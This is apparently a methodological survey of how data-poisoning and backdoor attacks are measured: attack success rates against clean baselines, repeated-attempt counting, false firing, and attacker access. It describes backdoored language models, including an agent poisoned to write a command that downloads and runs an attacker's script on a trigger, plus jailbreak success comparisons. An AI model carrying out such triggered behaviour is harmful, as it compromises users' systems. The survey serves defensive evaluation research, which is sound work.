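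| Attack | ASR on the clean model | ASR on the poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |
| Syntactic | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| BadNets | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |

The three attacks have almost the same attack success rate (ASR), but a model trained without poisoned data also gave the poetry attack's answer nearly four times out of five. The style attacks added even less on a hate-speech dataset, where the poisoned models' ASRs were between 89.6% and 94.0% and differed from the clean model's by at most 4.6 points.

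Shen and colleagues proposed reporting the difference, which they call the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|

Shen and colleagues give two explanations for the clean model's high rates. The model may misclassify rewritten sentences because they are unlike anything in its training data. A statistical test flagged 21.1% of the poetry-style inputs as unusual in this sense. Even if the clean model got all of those wrong, they would account for little more than a quarter of its 79.45% rate. Rewriting can also change the true label, and Shen and colleagues found examples in which the new sentence did express the sentiment the attacker wanted.

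These two cases should be treated differently. A wrong answer on an unusual sentence is a real mistake, and an attacker could exploit it without poisoning anything. But if a rewrite has turned a negative review into a positive one, a classifier that answers "positive" is right, and the input should not be in the test. *BITE* checks for this by separately measuring whether its edits preserve the original label. ASRD subtracts both cases in the same way.

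ASRD can be small even when the model has learned a good deal from the poison, because the clean model may already give most inputs the attacker's label. On the poetry inputs, the clean model gave 79.45% of them that label, so poisoning could add at most 20.55 points. It added 13.90, about two-thirds of that maximum.

The absolute value in the formula is a mistake because it hides the direction of the change. A fall in ASR from 20% to 5% gives the same ASRD as a rise from 5% to 20%. In the results Shen and colleagues report for these three attacks, the poisoned model always scores higher, so the absolute value doesn't affect their conclusions. But it also makes noise look like attack strength. If two clean models differ by one point by chance, their ASRD is one point whichever scored higher, so the average over many such pairs stays above zero. Plain subtraction avoids both problems.

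Some recent studies measure attack success on a model trained with clean data, and others don't. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) compared 32 training runs on poisoned data with 32 matched runs on clean data, and reported mean attack success rates of 51% and 0.25%. In the poison-rate experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, attack success rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% at a poison rate of 2%. Because these studies give both rates, a reader can calculate how much poisoning raised or lowered attack success.

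A clean model's ASR can be measured by giving the model triggered inputs and counting the targeted outcomes. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left it blank on the grounds that a clean model has no meaningful ASR, and *Ouroboros* (2026), on speech enhancement, also left it blank in a results table. In *MirageBackdoor* the missing rate was probably close to zero, because an older attack that failed in the same experiments produced the target answer at most 0.5% of the time. For the poetry attack, the clean model's rate was 79.45%, which a blank would have hidden.

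### A backdoored agent, counted two ways

The number of attempts can matter as much as the control model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., October 2026) reported attack success rates of 92.7% and 50.9% for the same models, depending on the counting method.

Their models are agents that carry out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The attacker wants a trigger to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger is a kind of file path that can occur naturally in a user's request. The other is a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads.

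Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. They repeated the process with three random seeds and tested each agent on about 1,000 new requests per trigger, with 32 attempts at each request. An attempt counted as a success only if the output contained the full command, so a mention of the attacker's web address was not enough.

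This test examines the command's text without running it, so Hu and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of the successes. It rated 98.5% of the commands set off by the file path as ones that would work, and 93.7% of those set off by the rare string. The table shows the averages at the end of training, for the more effective of two kinds of poison:

| Model size | File path: any of 32 | File path: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
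|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The any-of-32 rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 attempts succeeded. The single-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. If every request had the same chance *p* at each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the two would be linked by

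any-of-32 rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^32

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a single-attempt rate of about 7.9% would be enough to give at least one success in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. The measured single-attempt rate was 50.9%, which under the same assumption would make at least one success in 32 attempts practically certain for every request.

The formula fails because some requests are more likely than others to produce the command. About 7% of requests never produced it in 32 attempts, and the rest produced it in 55% of attempts on average. With the rare string, the successes were even more concentrated. Roughly one request in ten accounted for all of them, and those requests succeeded in about 17% of attempts. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 0.35% per attempt would be enough for 10.5% of requests to succeed at least once in 32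 attempts, but the measured rate per attempt was five times as high.

For a given single-attempt rate, the any-of-32 rate is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable. If the attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt for each of 100 requests, it will succeed at least once in 32 attempts on about 97 of them. If it always succeeds on ten requests and never on the other 90, both rates are 10%. Neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing how vulnerability varies across requests, so a study should report both.

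### When is each rate the right one?

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and with many users. The attacker therefore gets many chances and needs only one to work. This reasoning makes sense if the attacker wants, for example, a first foothold inside a company.

But Hu and colleagues' test repeats the same request 32 times, while different users will mostly send different requests. If a model has a single-attempt success rate of 1.8%, then 32 random requests, each tried once, will produce at least one success 44% of the time. The rare string's any-of-32 rate was only 10.5%, because repeating a request that never works adds no successes. For that trigger, the published any-of-32 rate understates the danger in the situation they describe.

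The any-of-*k* rate suits cases where an attacker can retry the same request and needs only one success, provided *k* is close to the number of tries the attacker can expect. The single-attempt rate gives the risk in any one encounter with the trigger. It also gives the expected number of successes, which at 50.9% is about 509 in 1,000 encounters.

Single-attempt rates are usually better for comparing models too, because any-of-32 rates bunch together as they approach 100%. With the file path, the 4B model's single-attempt rate is 4.7 times that of the 1.7B model, but its any-of-32 rate is only 1.8 times as high.

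Comparing results at different values of *k* is even worse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The study scored the new method on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, but the older one on a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak and resampled each one 50 times. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 31% for the same prompts with one attempt each.

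A detector's mistakes build up in the same way. If it wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, an attack that never works will have an any-of-32 rate of 27.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a jailbreak method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this method had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Hu and colleagues' measurement is less prone to this problem because they search for one specific command, which a model is unlikely to write by accident.

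### At which stage of training?

Hu and colleagues also measured ASR after each stage of training. For the 4B model and the file path, the any-of-32 rate was 30.2% after pretraining on web text, 92.0% after fine-tuning on example conversations, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after the final stage, reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The first figure averages three runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. All three exceeded 87% by the end. An evaluator who tested only the lowest run straight after pretraining would have concluded that the attack had failed. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early rates to the model not yet having learned the conversation format used in the test. With the rare string, the rate rose from 0.4% to 13.1% after fine-tuning and ended at 10.5%.

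The finished model's attack success rate is the one that matters to users. Earlier measurements help show which training stage strengthens or weakens the backdoor, but a low rate after pretraining is not evidence that the poison is gone.

### Control models and the single-seed runs

Hu and colleagues repeated the training without poison once for each model size. These control models never wrote the attacker's command, with or without the trigger, so subtracting their rate leaves the attack success rates (ASRs) unchanged.

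The poisoned models were about as capable as the controls. After pretraining, the 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the control model. At the end of training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the control, and matched the reference command exactly 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. The last two comparisons use 300 requests and a single control run, so they can't rule out a loss of a few points.

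Hu and colleagues also tried lower poison rates with the rare string on the 4B model. These runs used one seed each:

| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | full set | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The two lower ASRs amount to 8 and 14 requests out of 1,000, compared with none when the trigger was absent. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so these two models probably contain a weak backdoor. It is much less clear how ASR depends on the poison rate. ASR rises between the last two rows even though the poison rate falls, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise from using a single seed. The first row may also exaggerate the drop, because its seed had the highest ASR of the three run at a poison rate of 0.1%, where the average ASR was 10.5%.

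A 1.7B model trained on less text with a poison rate of 0.025% had an any-of-32 rate of 20.8% with the rare string, while none of the three 1.7B models at 0.1% exceeded 9.4%. The difference could come from the seed or from the amount of clean text, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

### False firing

In a backdoor attack, spillover takes the form of false firing, where the model produces the attacker's outcome even though the trigger is absent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* measures this as the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. False firing may reveal the attack to users, and measuring it also shows whether the model has learned the intended trigger or something broader.

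Ordinary requests are the easiest test of whether a poisoned agent writes the attacker's command without the trigger. Given 300 of them, the poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues never wrote the command after any stage of post-training. A stricter test uses the attack inputs with only the trigger removed. For the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues kept the task and surrounding text but replaced the string with a harmless identifier. The agents then wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. When a request was counted if any of its 32 attempts contained the command, the rate was up to 1.0% of requests, which is the figure to compare with the ASR of 10.5%.

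Inputs that resemble the trigger are harder still. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a specific three-word Latin sequence. For each language, the researchers made ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, both overall and in each word. They used these to study the models' inner workings, but the fakes would also show whether a backdoor responds only to its exact trigger or to any short piece of Latin.

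Even a precise backdoor will activate by accident if ordinary users type the trigger. *BadMoE* (2025) checks for this separately and finds none of its triggers in 2,464 ordinary inputs. This check matters most when the trigger is a common word. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests that case and lists each word's frequency beside the results with and without it.

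Many studies report a false-firing rate of zero. As with spillover, a larger test makes that stronger evidence, and a short calculation shows by how much. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3 ÷ *n*

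If a test finds no false firings in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false firings in a million requests. *CTCC* (2025), which uses a backdoor as a hidden mark of a model's ownership, reports no false firings in 200 conversations checked by hand and none in 5,000 samples from a public dataset. Both observed rates are 0%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.5% based on the first test and only 0.06% based on the second.

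Large tests are also needed to compare low rates that are not zero. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used 5,000 ordinary queries and found that false firing fell from 0.8–1.2% with one-word triggers to 0.1% with triggers of four or five words. That is a clear fall, from 40–60 events to about five, but the step from 0.2% to 0.1% is a difference of only about five events and could easily be chance.

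Repeated attempts at the same request don't count as separate trials in this calculation. Suppose a model's backdoor activates without its trigger on 0.2% of requests, and does so on every attempt at those requests. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 13% chance of including none of them, whether the evaluator tries each request once or 32 times.

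## What if the attacker wants task performance itself to fall?

In an availability attack, the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs measures both the harm to the task and the attacker's success. (If the attacker instead ties the loss to a trigger, so that a language model writes gibberish only when the trigger appears, the attack is a backdoor and the usual two measurements apply.)

An evaluator with only one measurement needs more comparisons to interpret it. Readers need to know how far accuracy fell relative to a control model, how far it would have fallen under random corruption of the same size, and how the loss is spread across the classes.

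### Comparing the loss with ordinary bad data

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) trained each classifier on clean data, then retrained it from scratch with the same settings after adding 3% more images, all poisoned, and measured the drop in accuracy. Their attacker knows the training data and the type of model, and uses a separate neural network to alter thousands of images at once, leaving the labels unchanged, so that a model trained on them will make more mistakes. For comparison, they also tried an attack that only changes labels, with the same 3% budget.

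| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Loss from changed labels | Loss from altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 points | 2.79 points |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 points | 1.50 points |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 points | 1.11 points |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 points | 4.29 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 points | 5.54 points |

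The attack on MNIST lowered performance most for logistic regression, but wrong labels alone would have caused more than half of that drop. After subtracting the effect of the changed labels, the drop was largest for the three-layer network (1.45 points, compared with 1.27 for logistic regression). On ResNet-18, a much larger network, the altered images did about 35 times as much damage as the changed labels.

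The changed labels are only a rough stand-in for random corruption, because Lu and colleagues used a fixed rule that replaces digit *y* with 10 − *y*. As printed, the rule leaves every five correctly labelled and gives zeros the label 10, which doesn't exist. A better baseline would pick wrong labels at random, repeat the run with several seeds, and corrupt the data in the same way as the attack. Lu and colleagues' attacker adds images, while Khan and Abusaqer put wrong labels on images already in the training set, which also removes correct examples.

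An attack meant to lower accuracy can raise it. One older attack in the comparison, designed for simpler models, raised the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.42 points. The drop in accuracy also depends on which model the attacker designed the attack for. Images made to harm logistic regression lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points, but they lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.12.

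### Ten points everywhere, or one digit gone?

Much smaller budgets can do more damage. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, attacked a network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every training image stops learning. In each run, they added 200 synthetic images meant to push units into that state, all with the same digit label, to MNIST's 60,000 training images, an increase of 0.33%. They tested each of the ten digits with two methods of generating the images, for 20 runs in total. In 17 of them, accuracy after five passes through the data was about 86–88%, compared with 96% for clean training. Ordinary mislabelling is unlikely to explain such a large loss, since Lu and colleagues' three-layer network lost only 0.05 points with nine times the budget.

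These figures are for the whole test set, and each digit makes up about a tenth of it. A loss of eight to ten points could therefore mean that the network got somewhat worse at every digit, or that it stopped recognising one digit altogether. The loss may be confined to one digit, since all 200 images carry one label and one run jumped from 86–87% to 94–95% in a single pass, as it might if the network had suddenly learned a missing digit. That is only a guess, but measuring accuracy separately for each digit would show whether it is right. If one digit accounts for the whole loss, the attack is much less indiscriminate than the overall figure suggests.

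*Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) separates these effects by plotting overall accuracy, accuracy on the poisoned class, accuracy on the other classes and the attack success rate (ASR). As the amount of poison increased, accuracy fell unevenly on the poisoned class and steadily on the other classes. An evaluator who checked only the poisoned class would have missed the steadier loss on the others.

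The measured harm also depends on when the model is tested. When Li, Qiu and colleagues added 200 images for every digit, 2,000 in all, accuracy was low at first but close to the clean model's by the fifth training pass. Ten times as much poison did less lasting harm, though it would have looked more harmful in a test after one pass. They note that the other runs might also recover with more training. They ran each condition only once, so the differences between digits could partly be due to chance.

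The same paper tests an attacker who can change only the order of the training images. Putting 100 chosen images first reduced final accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04%. For this attack, the equivalent of random corruption is another random order. A single clean run for comparison can't show whether the 0.89-point drop is larger than the usual difference between two random orders. Choosing 50 images lowered accuracy less (0.26 points) than choosing 20 (0.54 points), which suggests that chance alone can shift the result by a few tenths of a point.

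### Target damage and collateral damage

A subpopulation attack aims for a loss of accuracy too, but only within one group. Jagielski and colleagues define the group with a filter, a function *F* that returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. They then compare error rates on each side of the filter:

target damage = P(poisoned model is wrong | *F*(*x*) = 1) − P(control model is wrong | *F*(*x*) = 1)

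collateral damage = P(poisoned model is wrong | *F*(*x*) = 0) − P(control model is wrong | *F*(*x*) = 0)

Here P(… | *F*(*x*) = 1) is the probability of an error on a random input from the group. If the filter selects every input, target damage is the loss from an availability attack, and no inputs are left for measuring collateral damage.

Both quantities contribute to the overall loss in proportion to the group's share *s* of the test set:

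overall loss = *s* × target damage + (1 − *s*) × collateral damage

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a test set of 10,000 images, and poisoning reduces accuracy on that group by 50 percentage points without affecting accuracy on the other images.

| | Images | Control model correct | Poisoned model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the group | 200 | 180 (90%) | 80 (40%) |
| Outside the group | 9,800 | 9,310 (95%) | 9,310 (95%) |
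| Whole test set | 10,000 | 9,490 (94.9%) | 9,390 (93.9%) |

Overall accuracy falls by one point, as it would if an attack caused 100 extra mistakes scattered over the whole test set. Only measuring accuracy for each group distinguishes the two attacks, but the estimates are less precise for small groups. With 200 images, the 95% margin of error on the 50-point loss is about 8 points if the two models' errors are independent. When Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 400 groups, some groups did not appear in the test set.

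In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained on 25,000 images and gave the attacker a different 25,000 from the same collection. The attacker sorted images into 100 groups by similarity, as measured by a neural network. Each attack added images from one group to the training data with a wrong label, roughly as many as the training data already had from that group. The victim was VGG-16, an image network already trained on a larger collection, which they trained further on the poisoned data. In the five worst-hit groups, target damage averaged 61.6 points and collateral damage 1.3 points, with about 181 poisoned images per attack.

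Accuracy fell by 61.6 points in the target group and by 1.3 points outside it, but the group's 181 images are only about 0.7% of the training data. If its share of the test set is similar, the group adds about 0.4 points to the overall loss and the other images add 1.3, so roughly three-quarters of the extra mistakes fall outside the group the attacker was aiming at. Some of the loss outside the group may be chance variation between training runs. In one of the paper's experiments with film reviews, average collateral damage was −0.29 points, meaning accuracy outside the target groups rose slightly.

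The 61.6-point figure is also an average over the five most vulnerable groups out of 100. Over the worst ten, the average is 51.8. The choice of filter matters even more. When the attacker formed groups using a different kind of network from the victim's, average target damage in the worst five fell to 15.7 points. Groups defined by traits such as race and education can also be harder to attack, but the harm is easier to picture. In a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, one attack reduced accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

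### Why are some groups easier to poison?

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for the smallest amount of poison that would cause half of a group to be misclassified, rather than fixing the amount of poison and measuring the damage. They tested thousands of groups in the same census data, using linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary.

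The best predictor of how hard a group was to poison was how much a model's loss on all the clean data has to rise for the model to get that group wrong. (Loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to reduce.) If a model can misclassify the group and still do nearly as well on everyone else, the clean examples do little to counteract the poison. But when the group sits among similar people with the same label, a model that gets the group wrong will get many of those neighbours wrong too, so the attacker needs more poison to outweigh their examples. The group's size did not predict how hard it was to poison, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on it.

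Two groups of female clerical workers show how large the difference can be. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified everyone in both correctly. The attack needed poison equal to 2% of the clean training data (roughly 310 examples) for the women recorded as "unmarried", and 7% (about 1,100) for those recorded as "not in family".

The predictor may work partly because of the attack that Rose and colleagues used. That attack starts from a model that already misclassifies the group and adds examples that move the victim model towards it. This takes less poison when the starting model fits the clean data well. The predictor might work less well for a different attack.

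In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. They flipped labels on examples already in the training set, and found that larger models generally had more target damage than smaller ones of the same kind. At the highest poisoning budget they used on all three datasets, average target damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest on census records, 45% higher on comments and 22% higher on photographs.

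In one group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, poisoning reduced accuracy by 2 points in BERT Tiny, a small language model, and by 82 points in the larger BERT Medium. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's ability to learn a separate rule for a small group. Poisoning left two-thirds of the group's labels wrong, so a model that learns from the group alone will learn the wrong answer. A simpler model relies more on similar comments outside the group, whose labels are still right. This fits the finding for linear models, which were also easier to poison when they could treat the group separately from the data around it.

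The two studies' results seem to conflict on the effect of group size. Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups suffered more damage and that the smallest were almost impossible to poison, with average losses of 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. But they set the amount of poison as a share of each group, so the group of 314 received about 210 wrong labels and a group of 5,541 received about 3,700. Average damage was 48 points in the smaller group and 79 in the larger, so each wrong label did far more damage on average in the smaller group. Rose and colleagues instead counted poison as a share of the whole training set. Because the studies differ in both how they measure poison and the kind of model they use, their results don't show that group size matters for neural networks but not for linear models.

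### When the attacker wants longer answers

An attacker may also want to make a model more expensive to use, rather than cause wrong answers or lower its accuracy. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that makes a language model write far more than the user asked for. Users and providers pay for the extra text.

They fine-tuned four models to write either a short or a long summary on request. In 2% of the training examples that asked for a short summary, they added a phrase such as "Tell me seriously" and supplied the long summary as the correct response. An ASR would need a cut-off for what counts as too long, so they measured the size of the effect instead:

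inflation rate = average length with the trigger ÷ average length without it

Each comparison uses the same model and asks for short summaries with and without the trigger phrase. With the trigger, the poisoned models' responses were 6.2 to 7.3 times as long on court cases and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on news articles. In models fine-tuned on clean data, the phrase changed the length by less than 7%, so the phrase itself explains very little of the increase. The difference between the datasets roughly follows the training examples, in which long summaries were about five times the length of short ones for court cases and about three times for news articles.

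The inflation rate can't show whether poisoning has made ordinary answers longer, because longer ordinary answers would also increase its denominator. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore also compared poisoned and clean models on requests without the trigger. The poisoned models' answers were 95% to 112% as long as the clean models'. A 12% increase on every request could add more text in total than a sevenfold increase on a few. Some poisoned models wrote slightly less than their clean controls, so part of the range may be chance.

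The cost of a request also rises more slowly than the length of the answer. A court case in this dataset averages 1,108 input tokens, and its reference summary averages 30. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, which the paper describes as typical, an answer 6.7 times as long makes the request about 68% more expensive.

They scored the quality of the answers separately. A second language model rated each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance and for agreement with the source, with instructions to ignore length. For the smallest model and the trigger "seriously", the scores on court cases were:

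| Response | Relevance | Agreement with source |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary requested, no trigger | 3.63 | 4.26 |
| Short summary requested, with trigger | 3.88 | 4.36 |
| Long summary requested, no trigger | 3.91 | 4.34 |

The attack seems to improve the summaries because it makes them longer. Long summaries requested without the trigger score about as well, perhaps because they cover more of the case or because the judge still favours length. The triggered summaries are still a poor response to someone who wanted one sentence. Leaving length out of the quality score keeps the extra words from counting in both measurements, but a high quality score then doesn't show that the model followed the instruction.

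### Choosing the target before the test

In another version of the length attack, the trigger was the word "Briefly" in the request. The poisoned models also wrote long summaries when users asked for them "succinctly" or "compactly". Clean models wrote somewhat more for these words too, but the increase was much larger after poisoning. These long summaries are successes if the attacker wanted to affect every request for a short summary, but spillover if the attacker wanted to affect only requests with "Briefly". An evaluator who decides which goal to assume after seeing the results can make the same attack look either precise or widely effective.

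Choosing a group after seeing the results can even make a clean model look damaged. Suppose an evaluator compares two clean models, each 90% accurate, on 100 groups of 100 test images. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the group with the largest loss will typically show a drop in accuracy of about 10 percentage points. Real models share many mistakes, so the drop would usually be smaller, but it would still look like target damage.

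The evaluator should therefore write down the attacker's target before the test, including both the inputs and the outcome, then measure the target and everything outside it. This means measuring accuracy on inputs that match the filter and on inputs that don't for a subpopulation attack, and the length and quality of answers with and without the trigger for the length attack. An attack on all ordinary inputs leaves no other ordinary inputs to test, so the comparison with random corruption and the accuracy for each class are especially important there.

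## How should a study record what the attacker could write?

Readers can't tell from a poison rate of 5% whether the attacker could choose which 5% to corrupt. Suppose one annotator labels a tenth of a dataset and mislabels half of that share, while another labels half of the dataset and mislabels a tenth of that share. Both corrupt 5% of the labels, but the second annotator had five times as many labels to choose from.

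A study should record separately how much of the data the attacker can poison, which items the attacker can reach, what the attacker may do to them (insert, edit, delete, relabel or reorder), at which stage of training the attacker can act, and what the attacker knows about the model and the rest of the data. Results depend on all of these conditions, but studies often fold several into a phrase such as "the attacker poisons 5% of the data". For a backdoor, a study should also record how the trigger gets into the input.

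### The same 5% with different access

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, separated access from budget in an availability attack that changes nothing but labels. They write *k* for the share of training examples the attacker controls and *b* for the share of those whose labels the attacker may flip:

overall corruption rate = *k* × *b*

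With 10,000 training examples, the two annotators look like this:

| Access (*k*) | Local budget (*b*) | Labels controlled | Labels flipped | Overall rate (*kb*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 5% |

The main experiments attacked a logistic regression model that distinguished two classes, such as handwritten zeros and ones. Before each of 200 passes through the data, the attacker received a random share of the examples and worked out which label flips would turn the model's next update furthest from the one clean data would have produced. It then flipped those labels until the budget ran out.

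Accuracy fell as either *k* or *b* grew. With access to less than 25% of the data and a modest budget, the attacker could keep the model at the level of random guessing. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi conclude that, at equal *kb*, wide access with a small local budget does more damage than narrow access with a large one. They infer this from heat maps of accuracy over *k* and *b*, and don't quantify the difference. In a test with ten classes, an overall rate of 5% lowered accuracy by 10–19%, but they plot that result only against the overall rate, so it can't show which combination of *k* and *b* does more damage at 5%.

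Wider access helps the attacker because flipping some labels does more damage than flipping others. An attacker who can flip any 500 of 5,000 labels can choose the most harmful tenth, while one who can flip any 500 of 1,000 has to use half of them, including many less harmful ones. Suppose the damage from one flipped label averages 10 units and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The most harmful tenth then averages 18.8 units per flip and the most harmful half averages 14.0, so the same number of flips does about a third more damage.

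That advantage disappears if all labels are equally harmful, or if the attacker can't tell which ones matter and picks at random. The value of wide access therefore depends on what the attacker knows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker sees the model's current parameters before every pass. They also discuss a weaker attacker who knows only the model's design and has to train a stand-in model to guess which labels to flip. They think this attack would probably work less well, but didn't test it.

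Their attacker also gets a new random share of the data in each pass, and the original labels are restored afterwards. With *k* at 10%, the attacker has had access to more than half of the examples after seven passes and to over 99% after 50. The 5% is therefore the rate in one pass, and the share of examples mislabelled at some point in training could be much higher. This setting resembles collaborative training, in which participants keep submitting data. An annotator who corrupts a stored dataset once has a fixed share of it and must choose which labels to flip before training starts, so the experiments don't show how much that annotator would gain from wider access.

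### Which changes could the attacker make?

An attacker who can set labels may have an almost trivial task. NIST points out that such an attacker, wanting one input misclassified, can insert several examples with the wrong label. For that reason, researchers mostly study targeted attacks in the clean-label setting, where the attacker can't set labels. Clean-label backdoors also typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use wrong labels. A 90% success rate is therefore a much stronger result for an attacker who doesn't control the labels than for one who does.

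Such an attacker may still get the desired label most of the time. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) attacked an Android malware detector trained on labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. The attacker adds some features of a malicious app to harmless apps and needs VirusTotal to keep labelling them harmless. Suciu and colleagues built these modified apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 whose originals VirusTotal still considered harmless, 10,536 (89%) were also labelled harmless. Without this check, a reader wouldn't know how many of the modified apps would have counted as poison.

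Permission to edit records is also different from permission to add them. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, based partly on tweets about them. The list of vulnerabilities comes from public databases, so the attacker can't add one. The attacker can post tweets about vulnerabilities already on the list, which changes some of the features in their records but not the technical details or severity scores. This attack succeeded in 6% of cases, compared with 50% for the malware detector, where the attacker could add whole apps. The datasets also differ, so access may not explain the whole gap, but Suciu and colleagues attribute the low rate to the features that the attacker couldn't change.

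An attacker who controls more of each item's content may need fewer items. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) let the attacker design whole data points instead of only changing labels, and reduced a neural network to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. The label-flipping attacker's "less than 25%" comes from a different model, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the extra control reduces the share of poisoned data needed.

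A poison rate doesn't capture deletion or reordering. If an attacker removes every picture of a stop sign at night or, as in the experiment by Li, Qiu and colleagues, moves 100 ordinary images to the front of the training order, the training set contains no poisoned items, so the poison rate is 0%. Only a description of the attacker's action shows that there was an attack.

The attacker's permitted actions can change which defence looks best. In distributed training, a server combines updates from many participants, and researchers have designed robust ways to combine them when some participants send arbitrary malicious messages. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that plain averaging withstands attacks better than these robust methods when the attackers can only corrupt labels and the participants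 have different kinds of data.

### When did the attacker write, and with what knowledge?

Poison written before pretraining has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained language models on web text plus a small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The test used 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so the gap after fine-tuning could easily be chance.

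In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor instead of weakening it. So if a study records only "pretraining data", readers can't guess whether the finished model has the backdoor. They also need to know which training steps came after the poisoning.

Knowledge can matter as much as permission to write. Against the malware detector, Suciu and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 50% of cases with full knowledge of the system. They then weakened the attacker in several ways:

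| Attacker | Success on the attacker's own copy | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 10% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| Full knowledge, can edit only features from the app's manifest file | 32% | 32% |

An attacker who knows little has to practise on a stand-in model, and a crude stand-in can be easy to poison. An attacker with a fifth of the features would have expected to succeed about 80% of the time, based on the stand-in, but succeeded only about 3% of the time against the real target. Researchers who test a poison only on the model they used to design it are in effect assuming an attacker with full knowledge, and they should state that assumption.

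### How does the trigger reach the input?

A backdoor's ASR is measured on inputs that already contain the trigger. The attacker needs further access to put the trigger there, and getting it can be as easy as opening a chatbot account or as hard as hiding text in a document that someone else's agent will read.

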